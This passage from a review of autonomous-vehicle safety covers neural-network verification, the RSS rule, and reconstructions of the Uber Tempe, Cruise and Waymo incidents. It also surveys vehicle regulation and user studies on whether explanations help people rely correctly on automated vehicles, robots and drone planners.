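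| Image classifier with 138 million weights | Small changes to one or more pixels of a photograph leave the label the same | 18 of 18 proved |
| Simplified object detector | It still finds an object after small changes to the image | 66 of 72 proved |
| Indoor object classifier | The label survives camera movements such as a shift of 0.01 mm | 93 proved and 6 refuted of 100 |
| Flight controller for a simulated quadrotor | It remains stable within a given range of states | 68 proved and 12 refuted of 80 |
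| Traffic-sign classifiers | The label survives small changes to the pixels | None proved and 36 refuted of 45 |

The proofs are now limited more by the range of situations they cover than by the size of the network, although the driving model Alpamayo 2 Super is still about 250 times larger than the biggest network in the table. An ACAS Xu property can cover every encounter within certain distances, angles and speeds, because five numbers describe an encounter. A proof about an image classifier usually covers one photograph and its near copies. Engineers would like to prove that a car recognises every pedestrian, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian.

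Controllers are more promising because a few numbers often describe their inputs completely. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the winning team's claim that a new technique had more than halved the time for some stability proofs. Researchers mostly use other methods for whole driving systems. In *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2026) associate formal verification with modular stacks, while they associate end-to-end stacks with simulation and interpretable cost maps.

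The verifiers make mistakes too. In the 2026 contest, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about one type of image classifier, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT had given ten faulty answers elsewhere, and the designers of that test had removed most of the cases that would have exposed a false proof. An AI coding assistant largely wrote the second-placed tool, which gave no faulty answers in the main part of the contest. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

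Rounding also casts doubt on proofs. Most verifiers' proofs apply to exact numbers, but the computer on an aircraft rounds them, so a result very close to a limit can come out differently in flight. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex's own rounding meant its results were not strictly guaranteed.

Even a correct proof about each network doesn't establish that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because an encounter involves a series of advisories and each turn changes the next input. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to verify that following the advisories keeps aircraft apart. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined that question by working backwards from unsafe states, and found that the neural network version of the early prototype was unsafe.

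### Whether a guarantee is enough

The strongest reason to accept guarantees in place of explanations is that testing cannot establish very low accident rates. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, and calculate that demonstrating this would take around 30 billion miles, or a billion hours, of driving. Even that would be weak evidence, because a car with a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours has a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without one. A change to the planning software would mean repeating the whole test. Explaining the car's decisions during the test wouldn't solve the problem either, because the car may later make a dangerous decision that it didn't make during the test.

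A guarantee can also help to explain an accident, because its assumptions give investigators a list of possible causes, which a learned policy's weights alone do not. If a car that follows the RSS rule runs into the car ahead, then the front car braked harder than 8 m/s² or reversed, the rear car responded too slowly, accelerated too much or braked too gently, or a measurement was wrong.

The proof's weakest assumption is that the sensors measure accurately. If the true gap is 35 metres but the sensors report 42, the car does not brake, and it drives too close even though the proof is still valid. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and propose using at least two independent systems to detect every object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough for testing. This argument depends on the systems failing independently, but separate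 observers can make the same error, as the two Patriot batteries did when they mistook the same F/A-18 for a missile.

The other assumptions also need reasons. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance rises from 40.4 to 45.4 metres. If the model allows for a front car that stops instantly, the distance rises to 65.4 metres, and traffic no longer flows normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values. People would then need an explanation for a few numbers instead of for each stop, and experts could debate those numbers in public before anyone is hurt. This is an improvement for most passengers, but someone injured because the car ahead braked at 10 m/s² will still want to know why anyone chose 8.

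People can also misunderstand what a proof covers. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation, which is useful when a property sometimes fails. But it describes the second ACAS Xu property as forbidding "clear of conflict" from being the best advisory, whereas in *Reluplex* the property forbids it from being the worst. "Clear of conflict" is usually the sensible advice when the intruder is distant and slower, so the two versions define different behaviour as a fault. A pilot told only that the network "passed property 2" can't know which version it passed.

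An override can conceal a fault in the component it protects against, as it did when a backup system braked for a cyclist whom Motional's planner was not configured to detect. A passenger may not notice any difference between a planner that needs to be overridden once a day and one that never does. The first is more dangerous, because when the monitor or its sensor first fails, the failure is much more likely to coincide with a bad command. Engineers can reduce this risk by recording every command the monitor rejects, along with the planner's inputs, and investigating each rejection as a fault even if nothing was hit.

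## Reconstructing a vehicle's decision after an accident

Few people press for an explanation of a car's decisions until someone gets hurt. Some of those who want one after a crash have the legal power to get it. Safety investigators want to prevent the next crash, and regulators have to decide whether every car with the same software has a defect. Insurers need to know who should pay. A court may have to decide whether the manufacturer, a remote operator or another road user was careless. If there was no driver to ask what happened, they all have to get most of that account from the car's records.

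In the United States, two federal bodies do much of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. It doesn't assign fault, and the law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so a court has to examine the evidence for itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles and acts on defects.

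### What the records must contain

For a car, traceability requires:

- time-stamped inputs, including sensor data, the car's own speed and position, and any message from a remote operator
- intermediate results, such as the objects that the perception module detected and the paths that the prediction module expected them to take
- the chosen action, both as the software commanded it and as the car carried it out
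- the exact software version, with its network weights, settings and map
- the means to replay the decision, which usually means a computer that can run that version on the recorded inputs.

The clocks that produce the time stamps have to agree. If the camera's clock and the brake's clock differ by a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s will appear two metres from where it was, and the braking can appear to come before the event that caused it. The software version matters because companies update their cars often. If engineers reran the stop beside the traffic cone on a newer version, the car might drive past the cone, and they could wrongly conclude that the passenger had imagined the problem.

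### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. Uber gave investigators the data from the whole trip and a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software computed. Speeds are converted to km/h here.

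| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classed the woman | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
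| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, on a collision course |

An object's class affected its predicted path because the software assigned each class a typical goal. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

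If the woman walked at 1.4 m/s, she would have moved about 3.6 metres sideways, roughly the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact. Software that kept her earlier positions could have projected her path into the SUV's. Uber's software started a new position history each time it changed her label, so it had too little data to establish that she was crossing.

When the pedestrian was partly in the SUV's lane, the software planned to steer around her on the right. Three tenths of a second later, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Because Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, the software held back the brakes for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard and looked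 for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

Once the second was over, the software was programmed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently. It started the alert and slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 63 km/h.

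### What only the modules' outputs could show

The SUV slowed from 72 to 65 km/h in the last few seconds before the alert because it was going to turn right at the next junction. It had made that plan 3.6 seconds before impact, when it still predicted that the woman would stay out of its path. The investigators knew this only because they had the planner's output. Anyone who had only the speed record and the video would probably infer that the SUV was braking for her.

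| Record | What it established |
|---|---|
| Volvo's own control modules | Speed and other vehicle movements in the seconds around the impact |
| Forward-facing cameras | The woman's movements from about 2 seconds before impact |
| Inward-facing camera | Where the operator was looking |
| Perception and prediction outputs | First detection at 5.6 seconds, the changing classes, the predicted paths |
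| Planner outputs | The slowdown for the turn, the plan to steer right, the one-second wait |

The last two rows exist because Uber's modules passed named objects to one another, each with a class, a position and a predicted path. Because the objects were named, the NTSB could state that the software detected the woman early but failed to predict her path.

The record shows that the software classed a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, but not which features of the lidar data led it to do so. The NTSB reported that the software never classed her as a pedestrian because its designers had not considered people who cross away from a crosswalk. Yet according to the same report, the software could predict such a crossing for somebody it had continuously classed as a pedestrian. The changing classifications therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the missing goal for such a crossing.

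Investigators also depended on Uber for data. They could check its speed data against Volvo's modules, but only Uber's system had recorded how it classified objects. The video was also an unreliable guide to how visible the woman was. It shows her for only about two seconds, but a police officer who later drove the same SUV slowly towards the site at night could see a colleague in similar clothes from 194 metres away.

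Even this unusually full trace was not enough to establish the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone throughout the trip, failed to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. These findings relied on a streaming company's records, the inward-facing camera and Uber's files.

### Replaying a decision with one thing changed

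An engineer can test which part of the software led to the decision by replaying the recorded moment with one value or rule changed. She first has to check that the original software makes the same decision again when given the original inputs.

If she removed only Uber's one-second wait, the other rule would still have ruled out hard braking, because the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits by the time the wait began. The alert and the gentle slowdown would have started a second earlier.

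Suppose she also lets the car brake hard to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact. When the emergency began, the SUV was travelling at 19.3 m/s, about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that instant, it would have hit the woman at

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s,

or about 29 km/h. But at 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², more time than remained. With that limit still in place, the impact speed would have been somewhere around 50 km/h. These are rough figures that ignore the delay in the brakes. They suggest that the wait, the rule against braking for an unavoidable impact and the limit on build-up worked together, and that removing any one of them would have helped little.

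Uber later removed the wait, let the car brake to reduce the force of an impact and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and allow for people crossing anywhere. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber had changed so much at once that the simulation could not show which change prevented the crash. Engineers who had studied this crash wrote the new software, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

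Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The company ran 20 simulations, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. The simulated SUV avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Testing several variations is better than relying on one, because a small error in her assumed movement could change whether the car hits her. However, the model assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

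Replay becomes less reliable the longer it runs after the change. If the simulated car brakes four seconds before impact, a second later it is further back than the real car was, so the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would capture and a simulator has to generate new ones. The simulation also depends on a guess about how the woman would have reacted to the car slowing, since she might have hurried or stopped. An investigator can usually trust the first changed decision more than the simulated collision or escape that follows.

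### Cruise and the collision that the software misjudged

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from reports by two firms Cruise had hired, the engineering firm Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

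The taxi had tracked the pedestrian while she walked across the street. After the other car hit her, it classified her correctly only now and then. It finally braked in response to an unidentified object in its lane. Its front bumper hit her first, but its collision detector recorded a side impact, so the taxi pulled over out of traffic instead of making an emergency stop and staying where it was. A map error contributed, because the software did not register that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

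The taxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before the remote assistance team in Arizona could assess the situation. It dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h, then stopped again because one of its wheels was slipping. It had still not recognised that there was a person underneath, although one of its cameras had her legs in view throughout.

As in Tempe, a named intermediate result explains what the video only shows. The taxi pulled over because its software had recorded the label "side impact". But part of this modular stack was learned. The taxi had earlier accelerated while the pedestrian was crossing its lane because a machine-learning module predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The record contains that prediction but doesn't show why the module made it.

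People drew different conclusions from the same data because they compared the crash with different hypothetical scenarios. Quinn Emanuel stressed that it would not have happened without the other driver, which is true. Cruise wrote in its summary that the taxi "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Yet Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The software also did not account for a possible collision between the other car and the pedestrian. Koopman adds that its predictions for the two were consistent with a collision, so it had enough information to detect the danger earlier.

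Cruise recalled the software and claimed that the updated version would have kept the taxi stationary. NHTSA (2025) quoted this claim when it closed its investigation, after Cruise had stopped operating, but did not report a replay of its own.

### A video in place of an explanation

When Cruise briefed regulators the morning after the crash, more than 100 of its employees already knew that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian, according to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. Managers planned to show a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

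That afternoon, Cruise sent NHTSA a report that had to describe in writing the events before, during and after the crash. The written account omitted the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the account in a later report. It admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024).

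Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise, found no proof that the company meant to mislead officials in its briefings, but it did not interview those officials. Its finding is hard to reconcile with the later charge that Cruise had provided a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. On either account, a regulator can have a complete recording and still lack an explanation, because somebody has to point out which seconds matter and that person may have a reason not to.

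### Waymo, a school bus and a wrong answer

In January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus.

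The record of this decision has to cover the human agent's part in it. Investigators need to know which images the agent received, how sharp they were and how long the agent looked at them. A replay with the agent's answer changed to "Yes" could show whether the taxi would have waited, and a replay with no answer could show what it would have done without one. The preliminary report does not cover how the taxi's software had classified the bus or its lights.

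A single agent's mistake can't account for the whole problem. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses before Waymo's recall in December 2025, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall covered the software of 3,067 vehicles, and the January incident happened after it. The NTSB has since added a 25 March pass to the case, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Investigators will have to compare many decisions to find out whether they share a cause.

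The board is also investigating a collision in Santa Monica, California, where a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped cars. She reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) relies on video from a school and from the taxi. It establishes that the taxi was travelling at 27 km/h and braked, but doesn't say when the taxi first detected her, how it classified her or what path it predicted. Without those details, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the taxi reacted as soon as she came into view.

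In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report on the school bus incidents to take 12 to 24 months. Both Waymo cases were open when the NTSB last updated its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* in April 2026. By then it had completed only two investigations of automated driving systems, the one in Tempe and one of a slow shuttle in Las Vegas.

### The same crash with an end-to-end system

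Suppose an end-to-end system had been driving the car in Tempe. Its log could contain the same camera and lidar data, the speed, the network's weights and the paths it chose, updated ten times a second. Investigators could establish that until, say, 1.2 seconds before impact, the chosen path ran through the place the woman was walking towards. They could not look up whether the network had classified her as a bicycle or a stationary object, because it might have no such categories.

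Investigators could still replay the decision with one thing changed. They might erase the woman from the images recorded three seconds before impact. If the car's path stayed the same, the network had probably not been responding to her at that point. They might then put her back without the bicycle. If the car now braked, the bicycle had kept it from braking before. Each test takes work and requires the company's network weights and a good simulator, and the edit itself can affect the result.

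Some end-to-end systems also produce detected objects or written reasons. A recorder could store those too, which would give investigators something to test.

An end-to-end system's decision can be easier to reproduce than a modular stack's. A modular stack may behave differently in a rerun because two messages arrive in a different order. A single network given the same inputs and internal state should choose the same path, apart from small rounding differences between computers. The log has to include anything the network remembers from earlier images and any random numbers it uses, such as the noise from which Alpamayo-R1 generates a path.

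When a network makes the decision, investigators may also lose the reasons behind it, which is the larger loss. Uber's one-second wait was a written rule, so investigators could ask the company why the rule existed and judge the answer. If a network had learned to brake late, it could have done so without anyone deciding that it should. The company could describe its training data and tests, but it might have no reason to give for the delay.

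### What the rules ask for

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder rules | In force in the US and the EU | Records of the car's motion around a crash |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Records of who was driving, and a documented safety concept |
| UN Regulation on automated driving systems | Adopted, not yet in force | A safety case, with records and reports from service |
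| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted, for countries to write into their own law | A safety case, with monitoring and reports |
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | In force | A written report of each serious crash |
| EU AI Act | Reaches cars only through vehicle law | Nothing directly from the driving software |

An event data recorder stores a few seconds of speed, braking, throttle and similar data around a crash. US rules set the format for cars that have one, and the EU requires them in new cars. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule extending the recording period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20. These recorders were designed for human drivers, so they don't store how a vehicle's software classified objects or what paths it predicted.

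They may also miss collisions with pedestrians. One of the Volvo's modules registered a sudden deceleration only if the car lost at least 11 km/h within a second, but a 2.3-tonne SUV that hits a 70 kg person at 63 km/h loses only about 2 km/h from the impact itself.

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver attends to something else. It requires a "data storage system for automated driving", which logs when the driving system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. Some entries also include a coded reason, such as the driver overriding the system by steering. The log helps a court decide whether the person or the system was driving. These records would not be enough to reconstruct the decision in Tempe, because they don't include what the system had detected. They also give times only to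 the second, and the plan to steer round the woman became impossible within three tenths of a second.

The newer rules cover fully self-driving cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 as a regulation on automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists the regulation as number 185. Under the 1958 agreement behind such regulations, a new one enters into force no sooner than six months after the UN notifies the member countries, so this one cannot apply before late December 2026.

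The forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 alongside it, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This parallel text matters to countries such as the United States and Canada, which don't take part in the 1958 agreement. It has no effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into its own rules. Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

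Both texts centre on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. In a meeting record that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, the drafting group's co-chair explained that the drafts depend less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* adds that the global text requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. GlobalAutoRegs also lists revised data-recording specifications among the last amendments to the UN Regulation.

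A safety case explains why the manufacturer expected the car to be safe. It doesn't explain why the car hit someone, but it can help an investigator find out. If Uber had written down the claim "the operator will intervene within one second", investigators could have immediately compared it with the video of the operator looking at her phone.

NHTSA's Standing General Order comes closest to requiring an explanation, because companies have to describe serious crashes in writing. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision the same day and filed the required report five days later. The description has to cover what happened, but not how the software reached its decision. The company also writes the description itself, and the Cruise case showed that the agency may need other evidence to notice an omission.

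The EU AI Act lists vehicle-approval law in Section B of its Annex I, where the Digital Omnibus has now moved machinery. The act's requirements for logging and for information to users therefore do not apply directly to a car's driving software, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that affect them, but only for some uses listed in another annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A pedestrian injured by a driverless car cannot use this right to find out why the car failed to stop.

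## Whether explanations help people rely on machines correctly

A driver or drone supervisor has only a few seconds to decide whether to let the machine carry on, while accident investigators can spend months studying the records of those seconds. An explanation is useful to the driver or supervisor if it improves that decision.

Calibrated reliance means using the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A driver who lets the car steer towards a barrier is over-relying on it, while one who brakes every time the car correctly begins to overtake is under-relying on it.

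Suppose a program proposes 100 routes for supply drones, 80 good and 20 bad, and a supervisor accepts or rejects each one. The figures are invented to illustrate how two explanations could affect her decisions.

| What she sees | Good routes accepted | Bad routes rejected | Routes accepted in all | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 | 74 |
| An explanation that reassures her | 76 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 93 | 79 |
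| An explanation that exposes bad routes | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 | 88 |

She makes five more correct decisions with the reassuring explanation, but she also accepts 17 bad routes instead of 10, which is a bad trade if a bad route can destroy a drone or kill someone. The more informative explanation barely changes how often she accepts a route, so a study that measured only acceptance would miss nearly all of its benefit.

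Many studies measure trust, satisfaction or the feeling of having understood instead of reliance. Trust is an attitude, and people can trust a machine and still override it, or distrust it and use it because they have no time to do the job themselves. In *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) review influences on trust that include personality, weather and news reports of crashes, and they warn that explanations cannot address all of them. Satisfaction is an opinion of the explanation itself, and Krarup and colleagues measured it by showing people two warehouse plans side by side. The feeling of having understood is even less reliable. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones.

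Explanations don't always raise trust ratings either, according to *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), which reviewed earlier studies of automated vehicles. In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026), average trust was 3.10 when the car gave little spoken information, 3.97 with a medium amount and 3.94 with a lot. If the car drove equally well each time, these ratings can't show which amount of information produced the right level of trust.

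### What drivers and passengers do with a message

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a driving simulator for about half an hour. The students steered, and the car braked by itself for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. Just before it braked, a quarter of the students heard "Car is braking", a quarter heard "Obstacle ahead", a quarter heard both in one sentence and the rest heard nothing.

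Koo and colleagues recorded six aspects of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The messages significantly affected only one, how often the car strayed over the edge of the road. On average, drivers who heard only what the car was doing strayed 2.81 times, and those who also heard why strayed 1.06 times. The researchers suspect that "Car is braking" made drivers think the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. If so, the message led people to rely on the car for steering, which it could not do.

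Koo and colleagues provide only thin evidence that telling drivers why a car acts improves their driving. Their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, and with six measures to choose from, chance would produce at least one result that strong about 6% of the time. Hearing why the car acted also made no difference to drivers who had not heard what it was doing, although Koo and colleagues credit "why" messages in general with better driving in their abstract. They also report that drivers disliked the safest message most, but their published averages contradict this on the scale they describe. The car was designed to brake only for real hazards, so the experiment could not show whether a reason helps drivers override a mistake.

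Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested explanations with passengers on real roads. They used mixed reality to show passengers what the car had perceived, what it was attending to, or both, either all the time or only in risky moments. Although the display of what the car had perceived gave no reasons for its actions, passengers who saw it rated the car's usability and safety more highly, trusted the car more and felt more aware of the situation, with no extra mental burden.

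This seems to conflict with the simulator result, where drivers did better when given a reason, but the two groups had different jobs. Koo's drivers had to keep steering while the car braked, whereas a passenger mainly wants to know that the car has seen the lorry. The on-road findings are also mostly ratings. A perception display can reassure people wrongly, as it would have in Motional's test, where the planner ignored a cyclist.

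Passengers still make some decisions about whether to rely on a car, though fewer than drivers do. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) argue that explanations should match passengers' trust to the car's real abilities, not simply raise it. Even a Level 4 car works only within set limits, and a passenger who trusts it too much may take it out in extreme weather it can't handle.

The time available limits what an explanation can do. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) summarises studies finding that drivers preferred an explanation just before the car acted and that people wanted explanations mainly in risky situations. It recommends alerting drivers when they must take over, when self-driving begins, when conditions change substantially and when a sensor fails.

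*TimelyTale* recorded when passengers on real roads asked for explanations and trained a model to predict those moments. The car's movements and the passengers' physiological signals were among the most useful inputs. Such a system could avoid interrupting passengers who don't want an explanation. But the map study by Sreedharan and colleagues showed that people don't always ask for explanations when they should.

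### Helping a stopped robot

When a robot has already stopped, the person usually has more time and a clearer task. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) simulated a Fetch robot that had to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being hidden or too far away. They recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who had diagnosed every failure correctly without help, since they wanted non-experts.

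The remaining 70 first diagnosed six failures with no explanation. They then diagnosed twelve more, choosing a cause and a remedy each time, with one of five levels of help:

- no explanation
- the step that failed
- the failed step and the reason
- the failed step and the last step that had worked
- the failed step, the reason and the last step that had worked.

The reason for a failure was the most important part of an explanation. People who received it improved significantly more at finding the cause than people who had no explanation or who learned only which steps had failed or succeeded. They also improved more at choosing a remedy than the group with no explanation. A person who reads only "Robot could not find the object" can't tell whether to fetch the object or move whatever is in front of it. The fullest explanation was the most useful overall, especially for faults inside the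 robot that the pictures didn't show.

Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the fullest kind of explanation from the robot's recorded state. In a second study, with 41 people and a simulated office, the network's explanations helped people find the cause about as well as explanations written by hand. The improvement in choosing a remedy was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060).

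These explanations nearly stated the answer, so part of the gain came simply from people reading it. This is a minor weakness, because a homeowner with a stuck robot wants to be told the answer. But the first study's sentences were always right, so it didn't test whether people would notice a wrong one. The network's sentences matched the correct ones 82% of the time on average across ten trained versions. It sometimes confused "too far away" with "too close to other objects", and a person who believed the wrong sentence would move the wrong thing.

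### Novices and experts in Minecraft

Working alongside a robot that keeps moving is harder. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied such teamwork using a software robot in the building game Minecraft. The robot chose its actions with a decision tree that had four possible outcomes. Some people saw a short status message giving the outcome, some saw the whole tree with the active branch highlighted, and some saw neither.

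In the first study, 48 people watched recorded play and answered questions every two minutes. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the tree helped them predict what the robot would do next. The tree was the better explanation if judged only by how well people understood the robot.

In the second study, 30 people built an 89-part house with the robot as fast as they could. Each did this three times, once with each kind of explanation and once with none. Paleja and colleagues split them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how quickly they had built the house alone.

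| | Short status message | Whole decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the robot's decisions (first study) | Better | Better |
| Predicting its next action (first study) | No clear gain | Better |
| Novices' building speed | Faster | No gain |
| Experts' building speed | Slower with explanations | Slower with explanations |

The experts were slower still when the screen also showed how the robot guessed what they were doing. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot already behaved much as experts expected, so reading the explanations took more time than it saved. Participants rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, even though the tree didn't help anyone build faster.

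The researchers divided people into experts and novices after looking at the data, and each group was small, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. Building speed is only indirect evidence about reliance. The robot always cooperated, and people had no bad decisions to override. Still, reading about just four outcomes slowed people down, and a real planner has far more.

### Supervisors of several unmanned vehicles

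When a person supervises several drones or unmanned boats, software proposes a plan and the person decides whether to use it. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model for this job in 2014.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. Chen's model turns these into three levels of information that a machine should give its supervisor.

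| Level | What the machine shows | Example for a plan to search a harbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, state and proposed action | Send boat 2 to the north pier |
| 2 | Its reasons and constraints | Boat 2 is slower than boat 1 but has the better camera |
| 3 | The outcome it expects and how uncertain it is | Arrival in 9 minutes, or 14 if the current is strong |

The third level could matter most for calibrated reliance, because a supervisor who knows that the current is strong can reject the plan for that reason. The second level may only make the plan sound sensible.

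Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Thirty people directed a mixed group of simulated air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a plan, and the participants decided whether to follow it. The recommended plan was sometimes not the best one available. Participants worked with the first level of information alone, with reasons added, and with reasons, projections and uncertainty added.

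As the amount of information increased, people got better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. They also trusted the agent more, without taking longer to respond or reporting a higher workload. Because some of the agent's recommendations were wrong, this experiment comes closer to measuring calibrated reliance than the studies of drivers and robots above. However, the missions were simulated, and a supervisor in combat has to attend to more than choosing between plans.

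The results probably differ from those in Minecraft because Mercado's participants read about the plan to make the decision it concerned, whereas Paleja's experts had to read while their hands were busy. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) describes explanations for drivers based on the same idea of situation awareness, and reports that they helped people judge the car's behaviour accurately in unexpected situations.

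DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a much broader programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, covering both data analysis and autonomous systems. *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program: A retrospective* (2021), by David Gunning and colleagues, reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. How well an explanation seemed to work could also change as people gained experience.

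Separate teams reached these conclusions by testing different systems, so they are more useful as warnings to designers than as general laws. The first two fit the Minecraft results well, since people liked the tree whether or not it helped them.

### Explanations that reveal mistakes

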